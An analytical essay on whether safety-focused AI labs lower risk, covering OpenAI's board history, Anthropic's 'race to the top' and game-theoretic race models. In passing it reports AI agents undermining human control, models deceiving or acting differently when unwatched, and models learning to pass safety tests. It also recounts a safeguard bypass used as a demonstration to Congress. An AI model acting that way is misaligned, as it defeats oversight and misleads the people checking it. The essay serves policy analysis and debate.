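Supporters of the 2017 grant had called the board seat cheap because $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, published in April 2017, Hoffman drew the opposite conclusion from the same figure. He reasoned that if the amount mattered little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. The grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman expected that within a year, a donor looking for ways to make AI safer would see the list of grants and conclude that the experts agreed on OpenAI.

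One commenter asked whether OpenAI needed anybody's endorsement, since it had famous founders, plenty of money and all the talent it wanted. Another pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars had been pledged but not yet received, so $30 million might have mattered a great deal. Hoffman answered that in that case the grant had substantially enlarged an organisation he believed was increasing the risk. If OpenAI did not need the money, it was giving up the seat in exchange for the endorsement.

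Moskovitz's later account suggests that OpenAI didn't badly need either. He remembered Altman as friendly and happy for Open Philanthropy to join in, with no hard feelings if it declined, and said that young companies normally give board seats to major funders. If he is right, OpenAI gave up little by granting the seat, perhaps because it did not expect the new director to make it sacrifice much.

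Hoffman's argument shows that the grant had a downside beyond the $30 million, but not that the downside outweighed the benefits. A good director at the most important lab in the world could do enough good to justify a lot of misplaced goodwill. Supporters can also withdraw an endorsement, and the threat of a public resignation might give them some influence over a lab, but only if they are prepared to say why they are leaving. When Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, he cited a potential conflict of interest, which gave the public no information about whether the lab was being careful.

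### Whether "safety" came to mean an easier problem

Sarah Constantin also worried that OpenAI would change what people meant by AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had wanted to learn how to prove that even a superintelligent system that kept rewriting itself would stay safe. She thought this would take decades and require new fields of mathematics. Christiano was studying what he called prosaic AI, meaning powerful systems built with roughly the existing machine-learning methods. Constantin saw nothing wrong with starting on the easier problem, but because OpenAI was the largest and most visible institution working on "AI safety", she expected technical people to conclude that the easier problem was all that AI safety involved.

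They would have a motive to believe this. If safety was a branch of machine learning, a researcher could take a well-paid job at a lab, work on safety for a few years and return to ordinary research with a better CV. If it needed entirely new mathematics, the researcher would have to give up a conventional career to work on it. Hoffman added that OpenAI was watering down the term in another way, by implying that widespread access to AI was itself a safety measure.

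Christiano replied that the dispute was over which approaches could work. He understood MIRI's researchers to think his approach was close to hopeless, while he gave it about even odds of working. He argued that people should try the easy approaches extensively before rallying the field behind "a crazy hard approach". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who joined the discussion, agreed that Christiano's path was much easier than MIRI's if it worked, but thought it probably wouldn't.

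Nine years later, Christiano looks right about which systems to study. Machine learning produced the powerful AI of 2026, and much sooner than Sarah Constantin expected. Work on an arbitrary future superintelligence would have had little bearing on the models that companies have deployed.

It is less clear that his approach can control future systems. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that alignment remains difficult and that the industry is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He explained on LessWrong that companies train their AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that recent incidents suggest this can lead agents to undermine human control. A lab can therefore do much useful work on the behaviour of its present models, accurately describe all of it as safety research, and still have no reliable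 method for the systems it plans to build in two years. Sarah Constantin feared something close to this, although Christiano has never claimed that the problem was solved.

### Critics who leave or lose their posts

A lab can also outlast the people pressing it on safety. Natasha McCauley joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in November 2018, believing that its structure would resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the lab's leaders keeping the board informed, and in May 2026 she told the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported. She had resigned in November 2023, when Altman returned as chief executive days after the board fired him.

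Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She told the jury that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Staff could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the same work, so she left. Musk's lawyers chose these witnesses to support his case, and their views of Altman are contested, but nobody disputes that OpenAI closed the two teams.

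Money bought less influence as OpenAI grew. Open Philanthropy's grant was 0.3% of what Microsoft invested in January 2023. A donor who gives early to have a say later should expect larger investors to follow, who will usually want products.

Even people who leave in protest may be unable to say so. OpenAI's standard leaving agreement restricted what former staff could say about the company. Christiano confirmed in the LessWrong comments on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that he had signed it, though he disputed another commenter's account of what it meant in law and in practice. Karnofsky, who had recently spent about four years on OpenAI's board with a particular responsibility for governance, said when asked in 2022 that he didn't know whether OpenAI used such agreements.

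Defenders of safety jobs at the labs reply that people inside can be useful without winning every argument. Engineers who have lunch with a worried colleague every day are more likely to think about the risks. Employees see things outsiders never will, and they can document them or go to the press. If the lab's leadership or politics change, experienced people are already in place. These benefits are real, but most depend on somebody eventually speaking up, and well-paid employees can always find reasons to delay.

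A written safety commitment can remain in place after the people who fought for it leave. According to Tech Brew, Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI show that he pushed for a "merge and assist" clause in the charter. It would oblige OpenAI to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help that rival instead. The clause was Amodei's main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. This fits the wedge argument, since an insider used his standing to get a written promise while OpenAI still had little to lose by making it. But OpenAI's own leaders decide whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and Amodei, the person most likely to insist on the clause, left in 2020.

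### The departures that led to Anthropic

Amodei ran OpenAI's research, which gave him more influence there than an outside director could have. He left at the end of 2020. Jack Clark, who led its policy work, and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, left around the same time and helped found Anthropic. Christiano left in 2021 and started the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that doesn't build frontier models. Scott Alexander wrote that most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers had left "for poorly-understood reasons".

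The wedge argument seems to have failed at OpenAI. The people who left had joined early, helped produce the lab's best results and won their colleagues' respect, so they had met the argument's most demanding conditions. Most of them would presumably have stayed if they had thought they could make the lab more careful. Some may have left over money, personalities or research plans, but the lab still lost the people the argument relied on.

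The departures also weakened the remaining pressure. Karnofsky gave up his board seat because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy seems to have had no lasting right to fill the seat, although Helen Toner, a former employee, joined the board later that year.

A defender can say that the widening continued at Anthropic, where the people who had been asking for more attention to safety could now set the policy themselves. They brought several years' experience of building large models, which they could hardly have gained at a safety nonprofit. If Anthropic has reduced the total risk, OpenAI's early openness to safety researchers deserves some credit, though some of them might have learned the same things at Google.

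However, the original argument was about improving a lab that already existed. Founding another one has greater drawbacks, because it adds a competitor and leaves the first lab with fewer internal critics. It also starts the same process again. Anthropic has made its own promises, has attracted employees and donors who believe them, and now has investors who expect a return. If its founders' judgement changes under that pressure, its staff will be in the position Amodei was in at OpenAI and will have to choose between arguing and leaving.

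The departures therefore count against the wedge argument in OpenAI's case. Whether they count against it more generally depends on what Anthropic has done as an independent company.

### Christiano's return to OpenAI

In September 2026, Christiano went back to OpenAI as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the whole organisation, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

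He is backed by stronger powers than Karnofsky was in 2017. The Foundation owns about 26% of the company but appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time, according to a comment under Christiano's statement on LessWrong. Another commenter quoted a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general under which the committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models". The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to that authority. A director who finds that the company is ignoring the committee could therefore go to the attorney general, who already has an agreement to enforce.

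Critics doubted that this would be enough. One commenter objected that most of the danger comes from training models and using them inside the company, before any release. Nine people, including Altman, sit on both boards, so the overseeing board has largely the same members as the board it oversees. Another commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that the connection had led safety researchers to behave in "low-integrity ways", and that AI companies had captured much of the field.

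Christiano tried to take the seat without giving the endorsement Hoffman had warned about. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every developer by behaviour outsiders can verify. In its announcement, the Foundation nonetheless presented his appointment as a sign of stronger governance and called him "an independent voice". A respected director gives a lab some credibility whatever he writes about joining.

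He has since continued to speak out. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year at 4%. By November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Asked about the labs' work on better algorithms, he said, "I think they should stop that right now." Few companies have a director who says such things in public, and his statements are the best recent evidence that a safety-minded person can join a lab's board and still speak plainly. But the committee's clearest power is over the release of finished models, and the research Christiano wants the labs to stop happens long before a release.

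## The race to the top: a careful leader pulls its rivals up

The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had given up on making that lab more careful from the inside. They hoped instead to make other companies more careful from the outside, a plan Anthropic calls the race to the top. Competition usually tempts AI companies to cut testing short to release a model first. But if one company sells good models while taking visible care, the others may have to take more care too, or lose staff and customers to it.

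Amodei wrote in November 2026 that a race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to bring them about elsewhere. He distinguished this from hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic's existence lowers total risk in this way only if rivals act more safely than they otherwise would have, and if that gain outweighs the harm Anthropic does by making AI more powerful.

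### How one lab's care might spread

The simplest way is for Anthropic to publish the methods it develops for making models safer, which other companies then use without repeating the research. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei sees the company's interpretability research and its "constitutional AI" as public goods. Constitutional AI is a variation on RLHF in which the model does some of the human raters' work. It writes two answers and judges which better fits a written list of principles, and engineers use those judgements to train the scoring model.

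OpenAI later published its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Amodei said the spec had a lot in common with constitutional AI and counted it as an example of the race to the top. He added that Anthropic could learn from the parts that were new. But he didn't show that OpenAI had taken the idea from Anthropic, and OpenAI, with so many users, had its own reasons to write down such rules.

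Publishing research can also help people build more powerful AI. Anthropic generally keeps its capabilities research private for this reason, but safety research can have the same effect. When Anthropic posted its *Core views on AI safety* on the forum LessWrong in 2023, one commenter brought up Hyena, a new language model design from a Stanford laboratory, meant to handle much longer texts than existing models while needing less computing power to train. Its designers cited several of Anthropic's interpretability results and said they couldn't have done the work without progress in that field. An Anthropic employee replied that the company doesn't assume that any area of research is safe to publish. It weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

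Amodei puts more emphasis on hiring. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect, though less often, with customers and the media.

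Amodei's main example is mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah's team worked on it from Anthropic's early days and published the results, although the work had no commercial use for three or four years. Job candidates often gave it as a reason for joining. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that other companies soon had interpretability teams too. He thought some had started them because the research inspired them, and others because they didn't want to look less responsible than Anthropic. Anthropic then lost its advantage and had to find something new to be known for, which he considered a good result.

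This could work because few people can do research at the frontier, and a company that keeps losing them for the same reason will want to fix the problem. Setting up a small research team also costs very little compared with training a large model.

The evidence, however, is mostly Amodei's own account of private conversations that he prompted the candidates to have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that people who want a job at Anthropic will praise whatever they think the company values. The companies they turn down would then get a false idea of what matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still expects the effects to be good in most cases.

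Interpretability is also weak evidence of what would have happened without Anthropic. Some of the company's researchers had already found understandable components inside image-recognition models before they joined, and the field might have grown at OpenAI or Google if they had stayed there. The field was also still small in 2024, when Amodei guessed that about a hundred people were working on mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic alone had more than nine hundred employees at the time.

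Anthropic also hopes to inform the public and governments about the risks. A company that trains frontier models learns what they can do before outsiders can test them, and people have more reason to believe it when it describes dangers in its own product. In the LessWrong discussion, Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, described demonstrating Claude to members of the US Congress interested in AI. As he remembered it, he got around the model's safeguards so that it went along with his request for how to make rabies airborne, because he wanted to show the politicians how weak the safeguards on such systems were.

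This overlaps with the hope of influencing regulation. Clark wrote that his team tried to meet every policymaker who asked, however junior, and to give advice that was sometimes unfavourable to Anthropic. He expected that as AI became more important, policymakers would give more weight to labs that had "showed up" before it was in their interest. The team also pressed for better safety tests through NIST, the US agency that develops technical standards. A lab can also help by adopting a practice first, because its competitors will then find it harder to tell legislators that the practice is impossible. But the influence lowers risk only if the lab asks for rules that would lower it, as Amodei says his recent legislative proposals would.

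### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic says it builds powerful models mainly because much safety research can't be done on weak ones. That reason would apply even if no rival copied the company.

Some abilities show up only in large models. A critic in the LessWrong discussion cited Anthropic's own finding that language models got almost no three-digit additions right until they reached a certain size, when their accuracy rose abruptly to about 80%. If the ability to deceive a supervisor appeared in the same way, researchers without a large model would have nothing to study. An Anthropic employee said that even these abrupt changes usually happen over a roughly tenfold increase in computing, but wouldn't rule out faster ones.

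In 2023 Anthropic gave no example of a dangerous fault that only the largest models had shown, so its claim about problems near human level was still an expectation. The arithmetic result makes that expectation reasonable. It also shows that being first mainly gives a lab more time. A lab a year behind the leader would eventually be able to train and study a model that could add, but by then the public might have been using the leader's model for months.

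Small models have been useful too, because they have fewer pieces and are easier to study. Anthropic's researchers had early success in taking apart small language models, and found a mechanism that seems to explain much of how a model learns from the text it is given. Roughly, when a word appears again, the mechanism finds what followed it earlier and predicts the same thing. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Pemberton", the model is likely to predict "Pemberton" after the next "Mrs".

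Whether safety research needs a frontier model depends on the experiment, and for some experiments a small model is the safer choice. Anthropic planned to train harmful tendencies such as deception into models too weak to do damage, so that it could study how those tendencies develop. It said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm.

Anthropic also wrote that it had to develop models itself, rather than study somebody else's, to work on interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning. A researcher who uses a model over the internet can see its answers but not the computations behind them, and has only limited ways to retrain it.

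That argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers can download open-weight models only months behind the frontier, study their internals and retrain them, if they can pay for the computers. Anthropic has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. Such arrangements could give independent researchers much of what they need without another company building a frontier model. But a developer has to be willing to let the researchers in, and a lab with safety-minded leaders may be more likely to agree.

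The critic who cited the arithmetic result thought it supported the opposite policy. If nobody knows why abilities appear when they do, a prudent lab would stop making its models larger and study the ones it has, for example by trying to work out which of GPT-4's abilities researchers could have predicted from GPT-3. The critic saw no reason to expect a company that couldn't understand and control its present systems to manage it with stronger ones. Another commenter, looking back in 2026, called this a missed opportunity. The commenter thought the same research would now be harder and perhaps impossible, because the next jump in ability would probably be much harder to define and measure than arithmetic.

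In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee said the company was starting with the easier safety methods because researchers learn from seeing where simple methods fail, and because they need models trained with those methods before they can look for hidden faults in those models. Views inside the company varied widely, but on average its staff gave roughly equal weight to alignment being easy, hard and close to impossible. The employee called even a one-in-three chance of the worst case "absolutely terrifying". The critic suspected that Anthropic could use such an even spread to justify building larger models against any objection, by appealing to a different case each time.

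I think the critic is right that a need for experiments doesn't by itself justify training the next model.

Anthropic would also gain knowledge by studying its existing models for another year. The usual reply is that other companies would keep building larger ones in the meantime, so the case for staying at the frontier depends partly on the claim that others would have developed the same capabilities anyway.

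### The cost of being in front

Amodei has conceded that leading the field also speeds it up, but a lab may be able to influence its rivals without leading. In a footnote to his November essay, he writes that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

In 2023 a LessWrong commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company would stay near the front so that its research remained relevant, but not at the very front, so that it didn't make others hurry. This account is second-hand, but the compromise would have been sensible. Anthropic's best public model now ranks first, so the company is no longer following such a plan, if it ever did.

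Mowshowitz uses the footnote against Amodei, arguing that a lab has less reason to lead if it can improve its rivals from second place. Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and Mowshowitz thinks even the best of those practices are "woefully inadequate". Recruits can add to either effect. A researcher who tells Google that she chose Anthropic for its interpretability team gives Google a reason to start one, but if she says she chose it for the best models and the fastest-growing shares, Google has a reason to speed up.

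Anthropic's own examples suggest that it didn't need the best model to influence other labs. It published its safety framework in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, and Amodei says other companies had copied its interpretability work by 2024. A lead might matter more for practices that slow a lab down. When the leader delays a model by three months, its rivals are under less pressure to hurry, although they may use the time to overtake it. The leader can ignore a similar delay by the second-best lab.

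### What competition rewards

A company will voluntarily copy a safety practice if it expects to gain more in staff, customers and reputation than the practice costs, regardless of the benefit to everyone else. Cheap, visible practices should therefore spread fastest, while expensive ones that outsiders can't see should hardly spread at all.

Interpretability research and published rules for a model's behaviour are easy to see and require little sacrifice from a lab. Holding back a finished model requires much more. Anthropic held back the first Claude, but this didn't lead OpenAI to hold back ChatGPT. One LessWrong commenter guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, news of Claude's capabilities helped prompt a rival's product even though Anthropic hadn't released the model.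 Another commenter replied that Anthropic still deserved credit for not releasing Claude, and that OpenAI was responsible for its own launch.

Customers reward some kinds of safety, because they notice when a chatbot is unreliable and can switch to another one. In *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gives the example of a chief executive promising on a Sunday to fix a misbehaving model as soon as possible. But customers can't easily notice that a model would help a skilled attacker make a biological weapon, or that it would behave differently if it thought nobody was watching. Most of the harm from such a failure would fall on people who had never bought the product.

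Better tests could reveal some of these dangers. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* argues that the pressure to release models has given companies strong reasons to build alignment tools. It describes Petri, an automated auditor that uses realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour from a model. A second model then scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed having a measure that developers could steadily improve on.

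If companies compete for good scores, though, they may get models that are good at passing tests. Anthropic's staff warned in 2023 that in many of the worst scenarios, easy safety methods seem to work and then fail in subtle or sudden ways. A race for higher scores could then make every company more confident without making its models much safer. If ordinary commercial pressure is enough to produce such tools, labs that claim safety goals deserve less credit for them.

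Adler's main objection is that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every company acts safely. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed Anthropic's safety framework within months, but Adler points out that Meta took 17 months to publish one. A hypothetical example shows why the slowest company matters so much. Suppose four companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fifth has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 8.7%. If the four careful companies halve their risks by copying one another, it falls to about 6.9%. If a law instead brings only the fifth company down to 1%, it falls to about 4.9%.

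Adler therefore wants minimum safety practices for every developer, which he calls "lifting up the floor". He acknowledges that Anthropic has never, to his knowledge, claimed that a race to the top would be enough. Amodei said in 2024 that the industry's incentives would also need some carefully chosen regulation, and he has since asked for much more. They disagree mainly about how much labs can achieve by voluntarily copying each other's safety practices before regulation is in place.

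### Whether the plan depends on trusting Anthropic

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, which provided offices in Berkeley for people working on AI risk, made a more personal objection in January 2023. He worried that Anthropic's plan was to be the "good guys" who would do a lot of capabilities research, gain influence by the time AI became really dangerous, and then be more careful and reasonable than everyone else. Habryka didn't think this was bound to fail, but it required him to trust Anthropic's leaders. He said he could judge their character only slightly better than that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed two months earlier. Without that trust, he saw Anthropic as one more competitor in an arms race.

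Amodei in effect answered Habryka on the Lex Fridman Podcast the following year, though he wasn't replying to him. He said the plan was "not about being the good guy" but about arranging things so that every company could be one. He argued that if companies compete to behave well, it doesn't matter which of them wins or started it. He called arguments over who trusts whom "profoundly uninteresting".

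This is a good answer as far as copying is concerned, because a published safety method works just as well for a rival that distrusts Amodei. Trust matters more for decisions that Anthropic makes alone and in private, such as what to tell a government about an unreleased model, or whether to keep training one that has begun to look dangerous. In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Rivals will have no example to copy until Anthropic has to keep that promise, and until then outsiders have to judge for themselves whether it would.

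## The racing argument: one more competitor makes everyone hurry

Oliver Habryka's fear that Anthropic might be just another competitor in an arms race is much the same as what critics said about OpenAI in the month it launched, before Anthropic existed. They argued that one more strong competitor would make every lab hurry and spend less on safety, even if the newcomer meant well.

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Scott Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape human control, and will test any AI until confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Since careful testing might take years, Dr. Amoral wins any race with an equal start. Alexander had hoped that Dr. Good would have an advantage, because the smartest researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good.

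OpenAI had just promised to share its work with everybody. Altman and Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that if many people had powerful AI, the well-meaning majority would restrain the few who meant harm. Alexander was more worried about careless developers. If Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligence, publishes the design and then stops to test it, Dr. Amoral can download the design and run it right away. The most careless developer in the world then sets the pace for everyone. Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since the main danger would then be one company owning it all, but he didn't think anyone should count on either condition.

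Alexander suspected that OpenAI was responding to a race as well as causing one. People in the field had given him the impression that several teams were already moving faster than anyone had expected, and that a careful team could hardly keep up. He thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation".

Benjamin Hoffman's 2017 essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, focused more on competition. Hoffman believed that DeepMind had once had a comfortable enough lead to stop and check its work if it thought it was about to do something dangerous. Once OpenAI became a credible rival, that lead was no longer comfortable, and Hoffman argued that this made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone.

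This can happen even if both labs are conscientious, because each has more reason to trust itself than to trust the other. Suppose one team skips some safety steps because it fears that its rival will release a dangerous system first. The rival notices, worries that the first team is about to destroy the world, and rushes out its own AI, which is probably but not certainly safe. Hoffman thought this would matter most if AI could improve itself faster than people could respond, since nobody would then get a second chance.

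Hoffman's account depends on DeepMind using its lead to be careful. Hassabis had talked about pausing near the end, but Google owned the company and might not have agreed. Alexander still shared Hoffman's regret. In his 2023 essay on OpenAI, he wrote that people worried about AI in the early 2010s had mainly wanted to avoid a race by letting DeepMind work slowly and without hype. He blamed OpenAI's founders for wrecking that plan.

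### Openness and competition are different harms

Hoffman treated OpenAI's openness as a separate problem. A lab that publishes everything helps all its competitors, including the careless ones, but its rivals would still have a competitor to beat if it published nothing.

The complaint about openness mostly no longer applies to safety-branded labs. OpenAI was already retreating from openness by 2017, Anthropic keeps most of its capabilities research private, and Safe Superintelligence has published nothing of note. Alexander's argument now applies better to the companies that release their models' weights, most of which never claimed safety as their reason for existing. The complaint about competition still applies to all the safety-branded labs, especially the successful ones.

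Secrecy may make competition worse. Christiano, replying to Hoffman, suggested that rivals who actually shared their work would have less to compete over. Gan (2026) reached a similar result with an economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, if every lab publishes its capabilities research immediately, no lab can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying. But Gan assumes that all labs are equally careful, whereas Alexander's argument depends on one lab being less careful than the others. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published research too.

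### What OpenAI's defenders said

One of Hoffman's commenters objected that AI had never been a two-sided race, since other companies had research groups before OpenAI existed. An eleventh competitor should change the others' behaviour much less than a second would. Hoffman accepted that he might have overrated DeepMind, but pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also named only DeepMind and OpenAI as the leading contenders. He added that if OpenAI was one lab among many, its main effect was to draw attention it hadn't earned.

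Another commenter, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was beginning but thought DeepMind had done far more to start it than OpenAI had. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, which matters much more in Korean, Japanese and Chinese culture than chess does in the West. Schreiber expected governments there to respond by building bigger supercomputers. This is a fair defence of OpenAI, but it does little to defend safety-branded labs in general, because some of DeepMind's founders also worried about safety.

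Christiano conceded that people are generally harder to coordinate when they are split into one more group, but thought Hoffman had greatly overstated the effect. He argued that groups that want AI to go well, and can make believable promises about it, are free to talk and cooperate as closely as they like, so an extra well-intentioned group might well help.

He also asked Hoffman to imagine being in Musk's position and believing that Google and DeepMind would probably do something destructive. Would Hoffman really stay out because an extra competitor makes things worse, all else being equal? If not, Christiano said, their actual disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed to making AI go well than its competitors were.

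Christiano was probably right about where the disagreement lay. But his argument depends on rivals believing the new group's promises, and new labs have tended to be founded by people who distrusted an existing one. OpenAI's founders feared what Hassabis would do with powerful AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after losing confidence in its leadership. Founders with that history are badly placed to persuade the lab they distrusted to slow down with them.

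Founders also have a reason to doubt their own judgement, which a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Hoffman's essay raised as the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten well-meaning groups each make an imperfect estimate of whether starting a lab would help. If nine decide it wouldn't and the tenth goes ahead, the tenth is probably the one that most overestimated how much its lab would help. A founder who notices that other capable, worried people have chosen not to start a lab should take that as evidence against starting one.

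### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled such a race mathematically two years before OpenAI existed. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to a maximum *µ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

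The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also slightly raises the risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1.

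The number of teams matters because adding more makes each one less likely to win. Each team then expects less harm from its own carelessness, but the benefit of getting ahead is as large as before.

When *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 2/2 = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. If a third team joins, every team's safety level falls to 2/3 and the risk rises to 33%, even though no team has become greedier or less competent.

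If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Teams therefore take more care the more capable they are. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Hoffman feared something very close to this for DeepMind. Adding teams shrinks the average lead, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.5 with three when *µ* = 2.

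The table gives the risk of disaster when *µ* = 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Three teams, enmity 1 | Three teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 32% |

A third team raises the risk in every row if enmity stays the same. But if its arrival halves the enmity between all the teams, the risk is no higher than with two hostile teams, and in two rows it is lower. Christiano's reply to Hoffman depends on a new entrant reducing enmity, as in the last column. An entrant that makes the existing teams more hostile would raise the risk.

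Adding a team can also lower the risk in this model. If capability matters much more than cutting corners (*µ* = 8, for example) and each team knows only its own capability, a third team lowers the risk from 2.1% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins.

Information about rivals' progress generally raises the risk, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to gamble. But real rivals may be less predictable. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a developer that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, lowering the risk. A secretive lab could therefore frighten its competitors into hurrying even if it had made little progress.

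### Why a safety-branded lab doesn't fit the model

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity and dislike a disaster equally. A safety-branded lab claims to differ on both counts. If the claim is true, the lab should be happy to lose to a careful rival and should take more precautions than other teams.

Even a team with no enmity toward its rivals would have a reason to cut corners against a careless one. It would rather win with a safety level of 0.9 than lose to a team at 0.5. If lowering its own level to 0.85 greatly improved its chances of winning, it might do so for the sake of the world.

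The model also has no dates, so a new lab can't make dangerous AI arrive sooner by attracting money and talent, as OpenAI seems to have done. This omission makes safety-branded labs look better than they should. The model also leaves out the possibility that a new lab publishes a safety method that makes precautions easier for everybody, which makes these labs look worse than they should. Teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't learn from one another or make agreements.

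Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studied what happens when a developer believes it is safer than its rival. In the model, whichever of two developers deploys powerful AI first takes the whole prize, but a catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever causes it. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 90, a catastrophe costs 1,000, and a lab thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe. The lab expects to lose 210 if it deploys first and 200 if it lets an equally careful rival go first, so it prefers to wait.

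Now suppose the lab thinks the rival's AI has only a 75% chance of being safe. It would lose 250 on average by letting the rival go first, so it deploys, although it expects a terrible result either way. If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000 instead, the advantage of going first would grow from 40 to 90. So a lab that fears disaster more has a stronger reason to beat a rival it considers less careful. Tan calls this the Saviour's Trap, and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have all justified their companies' progress with some form of the belief that they are more careful than others.

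Going first can make sense. If the lab is right about its rival, and the rival is about to deploy, going first cuts the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 20%. But two labs can each believe the other is less careful. They can't both be right, and both may hurry when waiting would have given them time to make their systems safer. A safety-branded lab is especially prone to this, because it was usually founded on the belief that it would be more careful than its rivals.

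In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about competitors who share a danger. They model two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At levels in between, either pattern can persist.

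In Tan's model, by contrast, making a shared catastrophe worse never makes equally careful rivals wait. The models differ because Tan's developers face one final decision, and a developer who waits expects the other to deploy anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down, watch each other and speed up again, and a pause by the leader makes the world safer. Today's labs look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms because they release one model after another. Tan's assumptions may become more realistic if someone gets close to a system that could give its owner a permanent advantage.

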